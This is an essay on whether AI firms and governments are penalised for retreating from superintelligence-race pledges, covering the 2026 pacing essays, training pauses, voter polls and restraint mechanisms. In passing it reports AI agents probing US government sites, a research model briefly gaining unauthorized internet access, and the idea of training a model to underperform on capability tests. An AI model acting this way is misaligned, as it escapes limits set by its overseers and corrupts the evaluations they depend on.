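| Statement | Asked of governments or the whole industry | Taken on by the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' petition, July | American support for international tools to slow AI development | Nothing |
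| Amodei, September 12 | Common limits on the pace of AI within democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments | Giving outside evaluators the access that employees have |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, September 12 | Agreement with Amodei's direction | Nothing specific in their posts |
| OpenAI, late September | Nothing | No further training of its latest models until it had added safeguards |
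| Amodei, November 30 | A law on risk assessment, testing, evaluators, self-improving AI and pacing | No pre-training of the next model until at least January, and a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones |

Anthropic's only binding commitment in September was to the evaluators, who could report what the company was doing but would not by themselves slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the evaluators had since started work and that Anthropic hoped to formalize its newer steps over time. Those steps were therefore not yet firm rules.

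Nobody gave up the goal of building more powerful AI. Amodei wrote in his first essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." In the second, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition for stopping, like Suleyman's, depends on the company's own judgment.

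Altman and Brockman went further in one respect. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while also calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes the proposal that these limits should be "evolving" and that companies should demonstrate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes, who writes about education and technology, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. An evolving limit can indeed rise with every new model, unless someone outside the company decides when it can rise.

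The change of course was therefore smaller than the headlines suggested. Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" in 2025, and it can remain one at almost any speed. So September 2026 is a reasonable test of whether a company would be punished for publicly calling its own pace too fast, but a weak one of whether it would be punished for abandoning superintelligence.

### The limit set by the lead over China

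In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei also wrote that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could take six months longer over the next generation of models and still be three months ahead. If they took a year longer, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would be three months ahead, which Amodei would consider a serious danger to national security.

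The limit works somewhat like the pledge in the race example that lapses if the other side races. But Amodei assumes that China is already racing, and would end the slowdown only when China caught up. A Chinese company could shorten the slowdown just by making progress. Amodei wanted to keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement with it, because a longer lead would leave more room to slow down.

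Chinese officials have little reason to find this reassuring. If America slows down only while it stays ahead, it could still be the first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, somewhat later. Chinese officials would also have to trust America's estimate of its lead, which nobody can measure exactly. A company eager to start training again could choose a low estimate and truthfully say it was following Amodei's rule.

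President Trump said in late September that America was "leading China by a lot." By Amodei's reasoning, a large lead makes a slowdown feasible, but Trump treated the lead as something to protect. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump still told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes."

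President Trump, who had promised in 2025 that America would win the AI race, did not join the executives in calling for a slowdown. His refusal fits the lock-in claim but is weak evidence for it. Condon writes that Trump considers fears about AI overblown, and if he sees no reason to slow down, he would keep going whatever he had promised.

### Who objected

If the executives' earlier declarations had bound them tightly, their calls to slow down should have led investors to sell shares or withhold money, researchers to leave for faster companies, and customers to switch. Some of these people should also have complained that the executives had gone back on their word.

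OpenAI's investors did lose the very large share sale they had hoped for. In an interview released on September 12, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This suggests that he expected public shareholders to be less patient with safety work than private ones. If so, OpenAI avoided a penalty by staying private, and that penalty is hard to observe because it never occurred.

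But OpenAI also had financial reasons to postpone a share sale, and these might have led it to wait even if nobody had mentioned safety. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published in August by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the journalist 刘 (2026) reported that some shareholders were already disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter.

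Anthropic filed to go public on October 26 and announced five weeks later that it would delay training its next model, even though it had good reason to please prospective shareholders. New shareholders who dislike a slowdown can sell, but they will have little power to overrule it. According to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

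The evidence on how customers reacted is mixed. When Altman began talking about a pause, demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. By the end of November its annualized revenue had barely changed in two months, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If customers were leaving, the call for a slowdown was probably not the reason, because OpenAI's most successful competitor had called for one first.

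On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The subscribers accuse the companies' leaders of agreeing to compete less, which antitrust law forbids, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

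The subscribers' lawsuit is the most concrete penalty anyone has tried to impose for the calls to slow down, but it is not an audience cost. The subscribers object to rivals acting together, and could have sued even if none of the companies had ever mentioned superintelligence. The suit may still discourage restraint, because antitrust law lets a company stop alone, which is the worst result for a player in the race example, but puts it at legal risk if it arranges with its rivals to stop together.

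The staff mostly pushed the other way. Before the executives spoke, employees had signed the petition, some had resigned, and former researchers had published widely shared warnings. Amodei says in his second essay that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice after candidates told them this. He is describing his own company's appeal, but the petition makes it plausible that cautious companies find it easier to hire.

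Politicians were also more likely to punish companies for racing, despite Trump's attitude. That week, members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep them in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems.

The critics mainly complained that the executives did not mean their calls to slow down. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a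 leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the field.

None of them accused the companies of breaking a promise to build superintelligence, but the years of declarations seem to have made the executives' promises of restraint harder to believe.

### Training and releases

OpenAI had already paused some training before Amodei wrote his first essay. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, for the latest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyberattack abilities.

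Altman said new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI also began monitoring its training more closely, which, unlike a speech, is a continuing expense. It estimated that the monitoring would need about 20 percent as much computing as the training being monitored. Skeptics whom 刘 quotes wondered how outsiders could check that the safeguards were ready, and whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

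The second pause came two weeks after Altman endorsed pacing. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. Condon linked the announcement to reports of OpenAI's agents behaving unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different incident, in which an internal research model briefly used a faulty setting to get limited internet access.

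OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, less than a week after announcing the halt, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a Chinese news item based on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI gave that account on October 23. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened security and cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models. On October 22, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

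OpenAI stopped, added safeguards and started again, as it had said it would. But it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and a pause that short would hardly let a competitor catch up.

Anthropic's delay may turn out to be longer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. However, outsiders do not know when Anthropic originally planned to start. The decision may have delayed training by a few weeks, if the plan was to start in December, or not at all, if its data centers were not going to be ready before January.

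Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than a month after announcing its first pause. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing OpenAI's successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). These releases did not break any promise. Companies finish most of the work on a model well before they release it, and Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast. But if progress can stay fast during a slowdown, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise to slow down.

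### David Sacks's dare

Late on September 12, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," or an election-season maneuver. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, such as rules that burden smaller competitors more than large companies.

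A company that accepts the dare and slows down alone, at a real loss to itself, gives good evidence that it means what it says. But refusing doesn't show that a company is insincere, because it may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to fall behind those who don't. The players in the harder version of the race example are in that position, and the signers of the July petition described the companies' situation in much the same way.

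The dare also gave the companies a reason to keep their word, because Sacks had said in advance what he would conclude if they carried on as before, and many people in Silicon Valley listen to him. In effect, he tried to create an audience cost for breaking a promise of restraint, even though he opposes a slowdown.

Both companies then held back some training, though no law required it. This did not satisfy Sacks, who called Amodei's November proposal for legislation "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). If critics will say the same thing whatever a company does, their criticism gives the company no reason to do more.

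The charge has some force. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." His own company has the largest advantage, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would help it stay ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling prospective investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

On the other hand, companies that want to capture their regulators usually ask for protection from stricter rules and from lawsuits, and Amodei rejected both. Under his proposal, states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with the law would not shield a company from liability for harm it caused. The proposed limits on training would also fall most heavily on companies with the most advanced models.

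Anthropic's promises would still have some value if its motive were selfish, because a company that profits from a joint slowdown has a good reason to keep to it as long as the others do. It has less reason to go slowly alone, so Anthropic's conduct while rivals speed up would be better evidence of its motives than anything in the essays.

### Other reasons for the mild reaction

In the survey by Levy and colleagues, new information removed the penalty for backing out of a threat, and the executives had plenty of new information from the summer of 2026. Amodei based his case for pacing on two recent developments, and OpenAI explained both of its pauses by security problems. Investors might have severely punished an unexplained slowdown but forgiven one that followed a break-in by AI agents. If so, observers would have seen no penalty in September even though unexplained slowdowns still carried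 one.

Anthropic's delay in November is more informative because Amodei said that no incident prompted it. But investors who had read about rogue agents for months would have needed little persuading to accept it. By early December, they had also had only a few days to react.

The September 12 essay came 52 days before the midterms, when legislators had noticed that they could win support by cracking down on AI. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. An executive who expects a harsh law has a reason to propose a milder one, and may lose less by slowing down voluntarily than by waiting. The November announcements came after the vote, so electioneering cannot explain them, but the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing.

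OpenAI may have had less to lose by slowing down because it was short of computing power. A company that is turning away subscribers can move chips from training to serving customers and earn money from them immediately. Siddiqui reported the talk of a pause and the freeze on new subscriptions together, though nothing shows that one caused the other.

Finally, the four executives spoke on the same day. If the other three meant what they said, an investor or engineer angry with Altman for slowing down could not find a faster company by moving to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI. Audience costs would be easier to see if a company slowed down without a recent accident or an expected new law to justify it, while its main rivals publicly promised to keep racing.

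## Voters, governments and the cost of leaving the race

No government that declared an AI race has left it, so nobody has seen how voters would treat a president who slowed down. The nearest evidence comes from polls on how fast Americans think AI should develop and how much they care about beating China. If most voters dislike the race, as people in the tariff experiment disliked the president's threat, a slowdown could gain a president more support than the broken promise would lose.

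### How fast voters want AI to develop

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, and found that 64 percent held this view, while only 8 percent thought development was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said the pace was too fast.

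The poll came two weeks after the heads of four AI companies called for a slowdown, but public opinion was much the same before that. In February, 63 percent of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed that it was advancing too quickly.

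People who think AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want the government to act. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Only 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, so a president who slowed the race would gain little by saying that Altman and Amodei had asked for it.

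Few pollsters have asked about superintelligence directly. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Democrats and Republicans were one point apart. The figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody offers them an alternative. The respondents also came from online panels that anyone can join, which are less reliable than the random samples used by AP-NORC and Pew.

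The institute's other questions made respondents choose between two policies. The ban in the table would have covered only systems more powerful than today's, and only until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
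| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards. Advocates of a halt could quote the first figure, and their opponents could quote the second. Most of these voters apparently wanted someone to control AI development and would accept a halt if offered nothing better.

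### When China enters the question

Americans also want their country to lead. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Seventy-two percent gave it at least a 6, and RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House about the race. But in June 2026, only 43 percent of 3,488 adults told Pew that leading was extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

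The RAND and Pew results are similar when both include people with moderate views. RAND's 72 percent includes people who gave a 6 or 7, and Pew's total rises to 77 percent when the 34 percent who said leading was "somewhat" important are added. Fewer people feel strongly, with 37 percent giving a 10 in RAND's survey.

Respondents in both surveys could say that leading mattered without giving anything up for it. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred the careful option and two in ten the rapid one. But the careful option did not mention that America might fall behind.

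In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead (Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. In the firm's survey a year earlier, most voters had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, so voters do want to stay ahead of China, though most put safety first when they can't have both.

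That preference could weaken during a political campaign. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support for limits fell when the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, although only a minority still wanted rapid development. Opponents of a slowdown would raise that threat repeatedly, and a real Chinese breakthrough would probably move opinion more than a sentence in a survey.

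Older Americans vote more often than the young, and their reaction to a slowdown would be especially hard to predict. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. They were also the most worried group in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 73 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. Many of them would therefore have reasons both to welcome a president's decision to slow down and to fear it.

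Many voters don't know which country is ahead in AI. Trump said in September that America was leading by a lot. But when Pew asked Americans in June, 36 percent said China was more advanced, only 12 percent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. People who already think America is behind would have trouble noticing if a president stopped trying to win.

### The missing experiment

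These polls measure whether people would like a slowdown, but not what they would think of a president who slowed down after promising to win. No published experiment appears to have measured that either.

A 2018 survey experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, comes closest, though it included no president who made or broke a promise. Researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning and gave some of them a short news article. One version urged heavy investment to stay ahead, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third paired the same warning with a plea from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone. Only the article with Musk's warning alone clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement that America should invest more in military AI. On average, respondents weakly agreed both with investing more and with cooperating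 with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated.

A better test would vary what a president had said about the race and what the president then did. Suppose it produced these approval ratings, which are invented:

| The president had | Then slowed down | Then kept racing |
|---|---|---|
| Said nothing about a race | 55% | 45% |
| Declared that America would win | 48% | 42% |

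Here the declaration lowers approval by 7 points if the president slows down. It also lowers approval by 3 points if the president keeps racing, because some people dislike the declaration itself. The penalty for inconsistency is therefore 4 points. Yet after making the declaration, the president's approval is 6 points higher from slowing down than from racing. So an audience cost can exist but be too small to keep a leader in a race that voters dislike.

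Researchers would need to split the slowdown into two versions, one in which America slows down alone and one in which China does too. They should also add a president who had promised restraint. Three kinds of statement and three kinds of conduct would make nine groups, which would require about 3,500 respondents at Takei's figure of about 392 per group. A few weeks later, researchers could tell some respondents that China had taken the lead and show them attack ads about the broken promise, since a real president would face both.

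### What Washington has done since the Action Plan

The Trump administration has mostly acted in line with its July 2025 declaration. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In December he ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, only 16 percent of voters in an AI Policy Institute survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

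Trump's decision to allow chip sales to China is harder to reconcile with a promise to win. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers there if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. Members of Congress from both parties objected that he was helping the rival he had promised to beat. The administration's defenders replied that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. There is no clear sign that voters punished him, but few of them follow export rules, so the case is better evidence of how easily a president can explain such a step than of how voters would judge a slowdown they had heard about.

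The White House's 2026 plan to vet frontier models, the most capable ones, is also a partial change of direction. In January 2025, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required companies to share safety test results with the government. But the Action Plan had already called for officials to evaluate national security risks in frontier models, so Trump could describe vetting as part of winning the race. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, taken while rival federal proposals were circulating, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. Two-thirds of Republicans supported a formal review before release.

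A company can stay in the race while its models are vetted, because it can train the next one while officials examine the last. Trump's words and conduct still agree on the pace of development. He opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His September agreement with Xi to share information about AI dangers did not limit what either country could build.

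### Chinese policy and Chinese companies

Beijing's official goals mostly concern the use of AI. The "AI+" policy of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models no more capable than today's, so it could agree to limit frontier development without abandoning its best-known current policy. Alibaba would have to abandon Eddie Wu's plan for superintelligence, but that plan is a company's ambition, and the Chinese government would not break any promise of its own by restraining it.

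The Chinese government came closer to a declaration in 2017, when it said it wanted the country to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. A joint slowdown that kept America ahead would make this goal harder to achieve. The government could still claim success, since nobody has defined what makes a country the main center.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that China would accept limits. It quotes computer scientist Wen Gao, who wrote in the official newspaper *People's Daily* that AI is the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers." It also reads China's position paper on global AI governance as a warning against any framework that might contain the country's progress. On this reading, Chinese officials object less to slowing down than to a rule that would keep China in second place, as Amodei's plan to preserve a democratic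 lead would.

China's conduct fits both descriptions. In July 2025, three days after Trump's summit speech, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Two months later, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which suggests they wanted China to depend less on American suppliers, even if its companies had to use weaker hardware for a while.

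Chinese and American researchers have kept working together on safety. In March 2026, a group from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. But China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) found that the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. The September agreement between Trump and Xi only began to change this.

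Very little is known about how the Chinese public would react to a slowdown. Weiss and Dafoe's experiments on territorial disputes suggest that citizens would accept a slowdown if the government promised later success. An international survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI. Beijing might therefore have to explain an agreement with Washington more fully at home than a slowdown it presented as its own decision.

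### Who could make a president pay

Public opinion explains little of what the US government has done. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people polled supported the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, but warn that growing public concern does not necessarily change policy. Two years later, Trump promised to win the race anyway. His administration became more interested in safety in 2026, but the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed between February and September, so something other than voters probably caused the shift. The obvious candidates are the dangerous abilities of new models and the companies' own warnings.

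Voters also have no obvious way to express their unhappiness. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new regulations. Yet in AP-NORC's poll, only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had a small advantage in a *New York Times*/Siena poll two weeks earlier. If voters do not think the other party would do better, the president's party has little to fear from their disapproval.

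People with money or careers at stake are better organized than voters who think AI is moving too fast. A contractor who expects to lose a large order will phone a senator the same day, but a voter who tells a pollster about that concern may never mention it again. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that some who promote the race with China sincerely worry about it, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

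These groups would resist a slowdown even if Trump had never given a speech about AI, so their pressure is not an audience cost. His declaration may still help them, since they can accuse him of conceding defeat when their real complaint is a canceled contract. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which received Defense Department awards in 2025, have leaders who backed a slower pace in 2026. If those leaders keep to that position, a president who wanted to slow down would face less opposition from contractors than Transformer's account implies, though chipmakers and data center builders have not joined them.

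Trump gives rivalry with China as his reason for refusing to slow down, and that rivalry too would exist without any declaration. How much weight this reason deserves depends on what a country would lose by coming second. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not rehearse destroying the rival's whole arsenal at once, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, the United States could come second and still be safe from conquest.

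In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A president who thinks that second place means national ruin will keep racing regardless of the polls or Fearon's work. Changing this president's mind requires changing the estimate of the danger, and easing the embarrassment of a broken promise would achieve very little.

But politicians may come to fear voters more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes Matthew Levendusky, whose experiment on excuses for backing down is described earlier, saying there are "real potential rewards to either party" that can convince the public it has the right approach to AI. Data centers, which are visible and which people fear will raise their electricity bills, were already a prominent issue in major races before the November midterms. The Constitution bars Trump from another term, so any electoral penalty or reward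 for his policy would go to the candidates who follow him.

### Public promises of restraint

In November 2026, several governments and the United Nations made or proposed public commitments to develop AI more carefully. The first was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

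On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

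| Commitment | What would count as a breach | Who could detect it | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Hiding a serious incident, or refusing an outside test that was clearly appropriate | Outside testers, victims, employees and journalists | Other signatories, by withholding their own alerts; customers and staff of the companies |
| Manchester Compact | Unknown until countries agree on a text | Independent checkers, if governments and companies let them in | Other G20 governments; in Britain, Parliament and voters |
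| UN framework | Before an agreement, only missing the one-year target | Anyone with a calendar | No one in particular, since no country has promised to meet the target |

The alerts are the most enforceable part of the Paris Call, because a signatory that kept quiet about an incident would risk losing useful warnings from the others. The promise of testing is much weaker, because a company can skip a test and say it was not appropriate. Neither promise slows anyone down, since a signatory could test every model and report every accident while still racing as fast as it liked.

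Burnham has staked more of his reputation than the other leaders have, by naming the compact after the city where he was mayor and agreeing to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. British voters could judge him for failing to get an agreement, which would give him a reason to negotiate hard but might also tempt him to accept a vague text that every G20 member could sign. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he also suggested international principles should come before a British AI law. A law would let British courts punish companies in Britain even if the United States and China agreed to nothing.

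The UN appeal has the clearest deadline of the three, but Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so a successor will be accountable for it. If countries agreed on a framework, the UN Security Council would be unlikely to enforce it, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

All three efforts need the two leading countries, and it is unclear whether people there would defend an international promise. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans rated their country's dominance in AI as very important but still preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to govern it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, American respondents had no clear preference between national and international regulation. The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent of likely voters supported coordinating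 with allies on standards, one of the lowest levels of support for any safety measure in its survey, while 26 percent opposed it. An American president who broke such an agreement would probably face more complaints from the Canadian and French governments than from American voters.

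## Ways to make a promise of restraint costly to break

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the chief executives of six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) adds that legislation may follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

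A company could break this accord at little risk. Outsiders might never learn of the breach, and nobody has the job of punishing it. Many promises of restraint are also so vague that a company can deny having broken them. Even a heavy penalty may stop mattering once powerful AI has made the company much richer or stronger. A better promise would have a precise trigger, breaches that outsiders can see, someone able to punish them, and a penalty that still matters after such a shift in power.

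### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct changes it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these categories to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, because only a breach costs anything | A public commitment to test models |
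| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, often repeatedly | No | Keeping account of how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, because the sender can earn some of it back | Investing in models whose workings people can understand |

Quek's example of an installment cost is the yearly upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country, whereas building the base is a sunk cost. Chip accounting is similar to the upkeep, since a company has to pay for staff, records and equipment as long as the scheme lasts. The expense alone is weak evidence of restraint, because a country that planned to abuse its lead would pay it too, as Patell and Guest showed in their model.

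But in practice a company can stop paying, and others may notice when it does. A company that switched off its chip accounting would alert its rivals before it had finished a forbidden training run. A new chief executive who keeps paying also gives fresh evidence of restraint, which money spent by a predecessor years ago does not provide.

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters. They are expensive but reduce its losses if it later goes to war, so building them makes a threat to fight more believable. A promise of restraint instead needs a cost that the sender can partly recover by holding back. Suppose a company spends 5 on making its models easier to understand. This saves it 4 in testing if it develops them slowly under supervision, but nothing if it races and skips the tests. Racing becomes 4 less attractive relative to holding back, which is more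 than the penalty of 3 that made both players stop in the race example.

This works even if voters don't care about the promise and foreign governments can no longer punish a company for breaking it. But a company that races may also profit from understanding its models, in which case the saving gives it no reason to slow down. The saving may also be tiny compared with what the company hopes to win.

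### Thresholds and evaluators

In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an "if-then" rule for pacing. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to serving customers. People who doubt that AI will soon automate research could easily accept such a rule, since they don't expect it ever to apply.

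In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, suggested requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and, eventually, 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its own models would pay for all the work and give its competitors the results.

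Companies could still evade numerical limits by generating training data before the limits applied, or by training a model to do badly on tests of its abilities. Some proposals don't specify numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules gave much more detail on overriding state laws than on thresholds, measurements or who would do the assessments.

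Outside evaluators would make breaches easier to see. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," Amodei wrote (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees so they can check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

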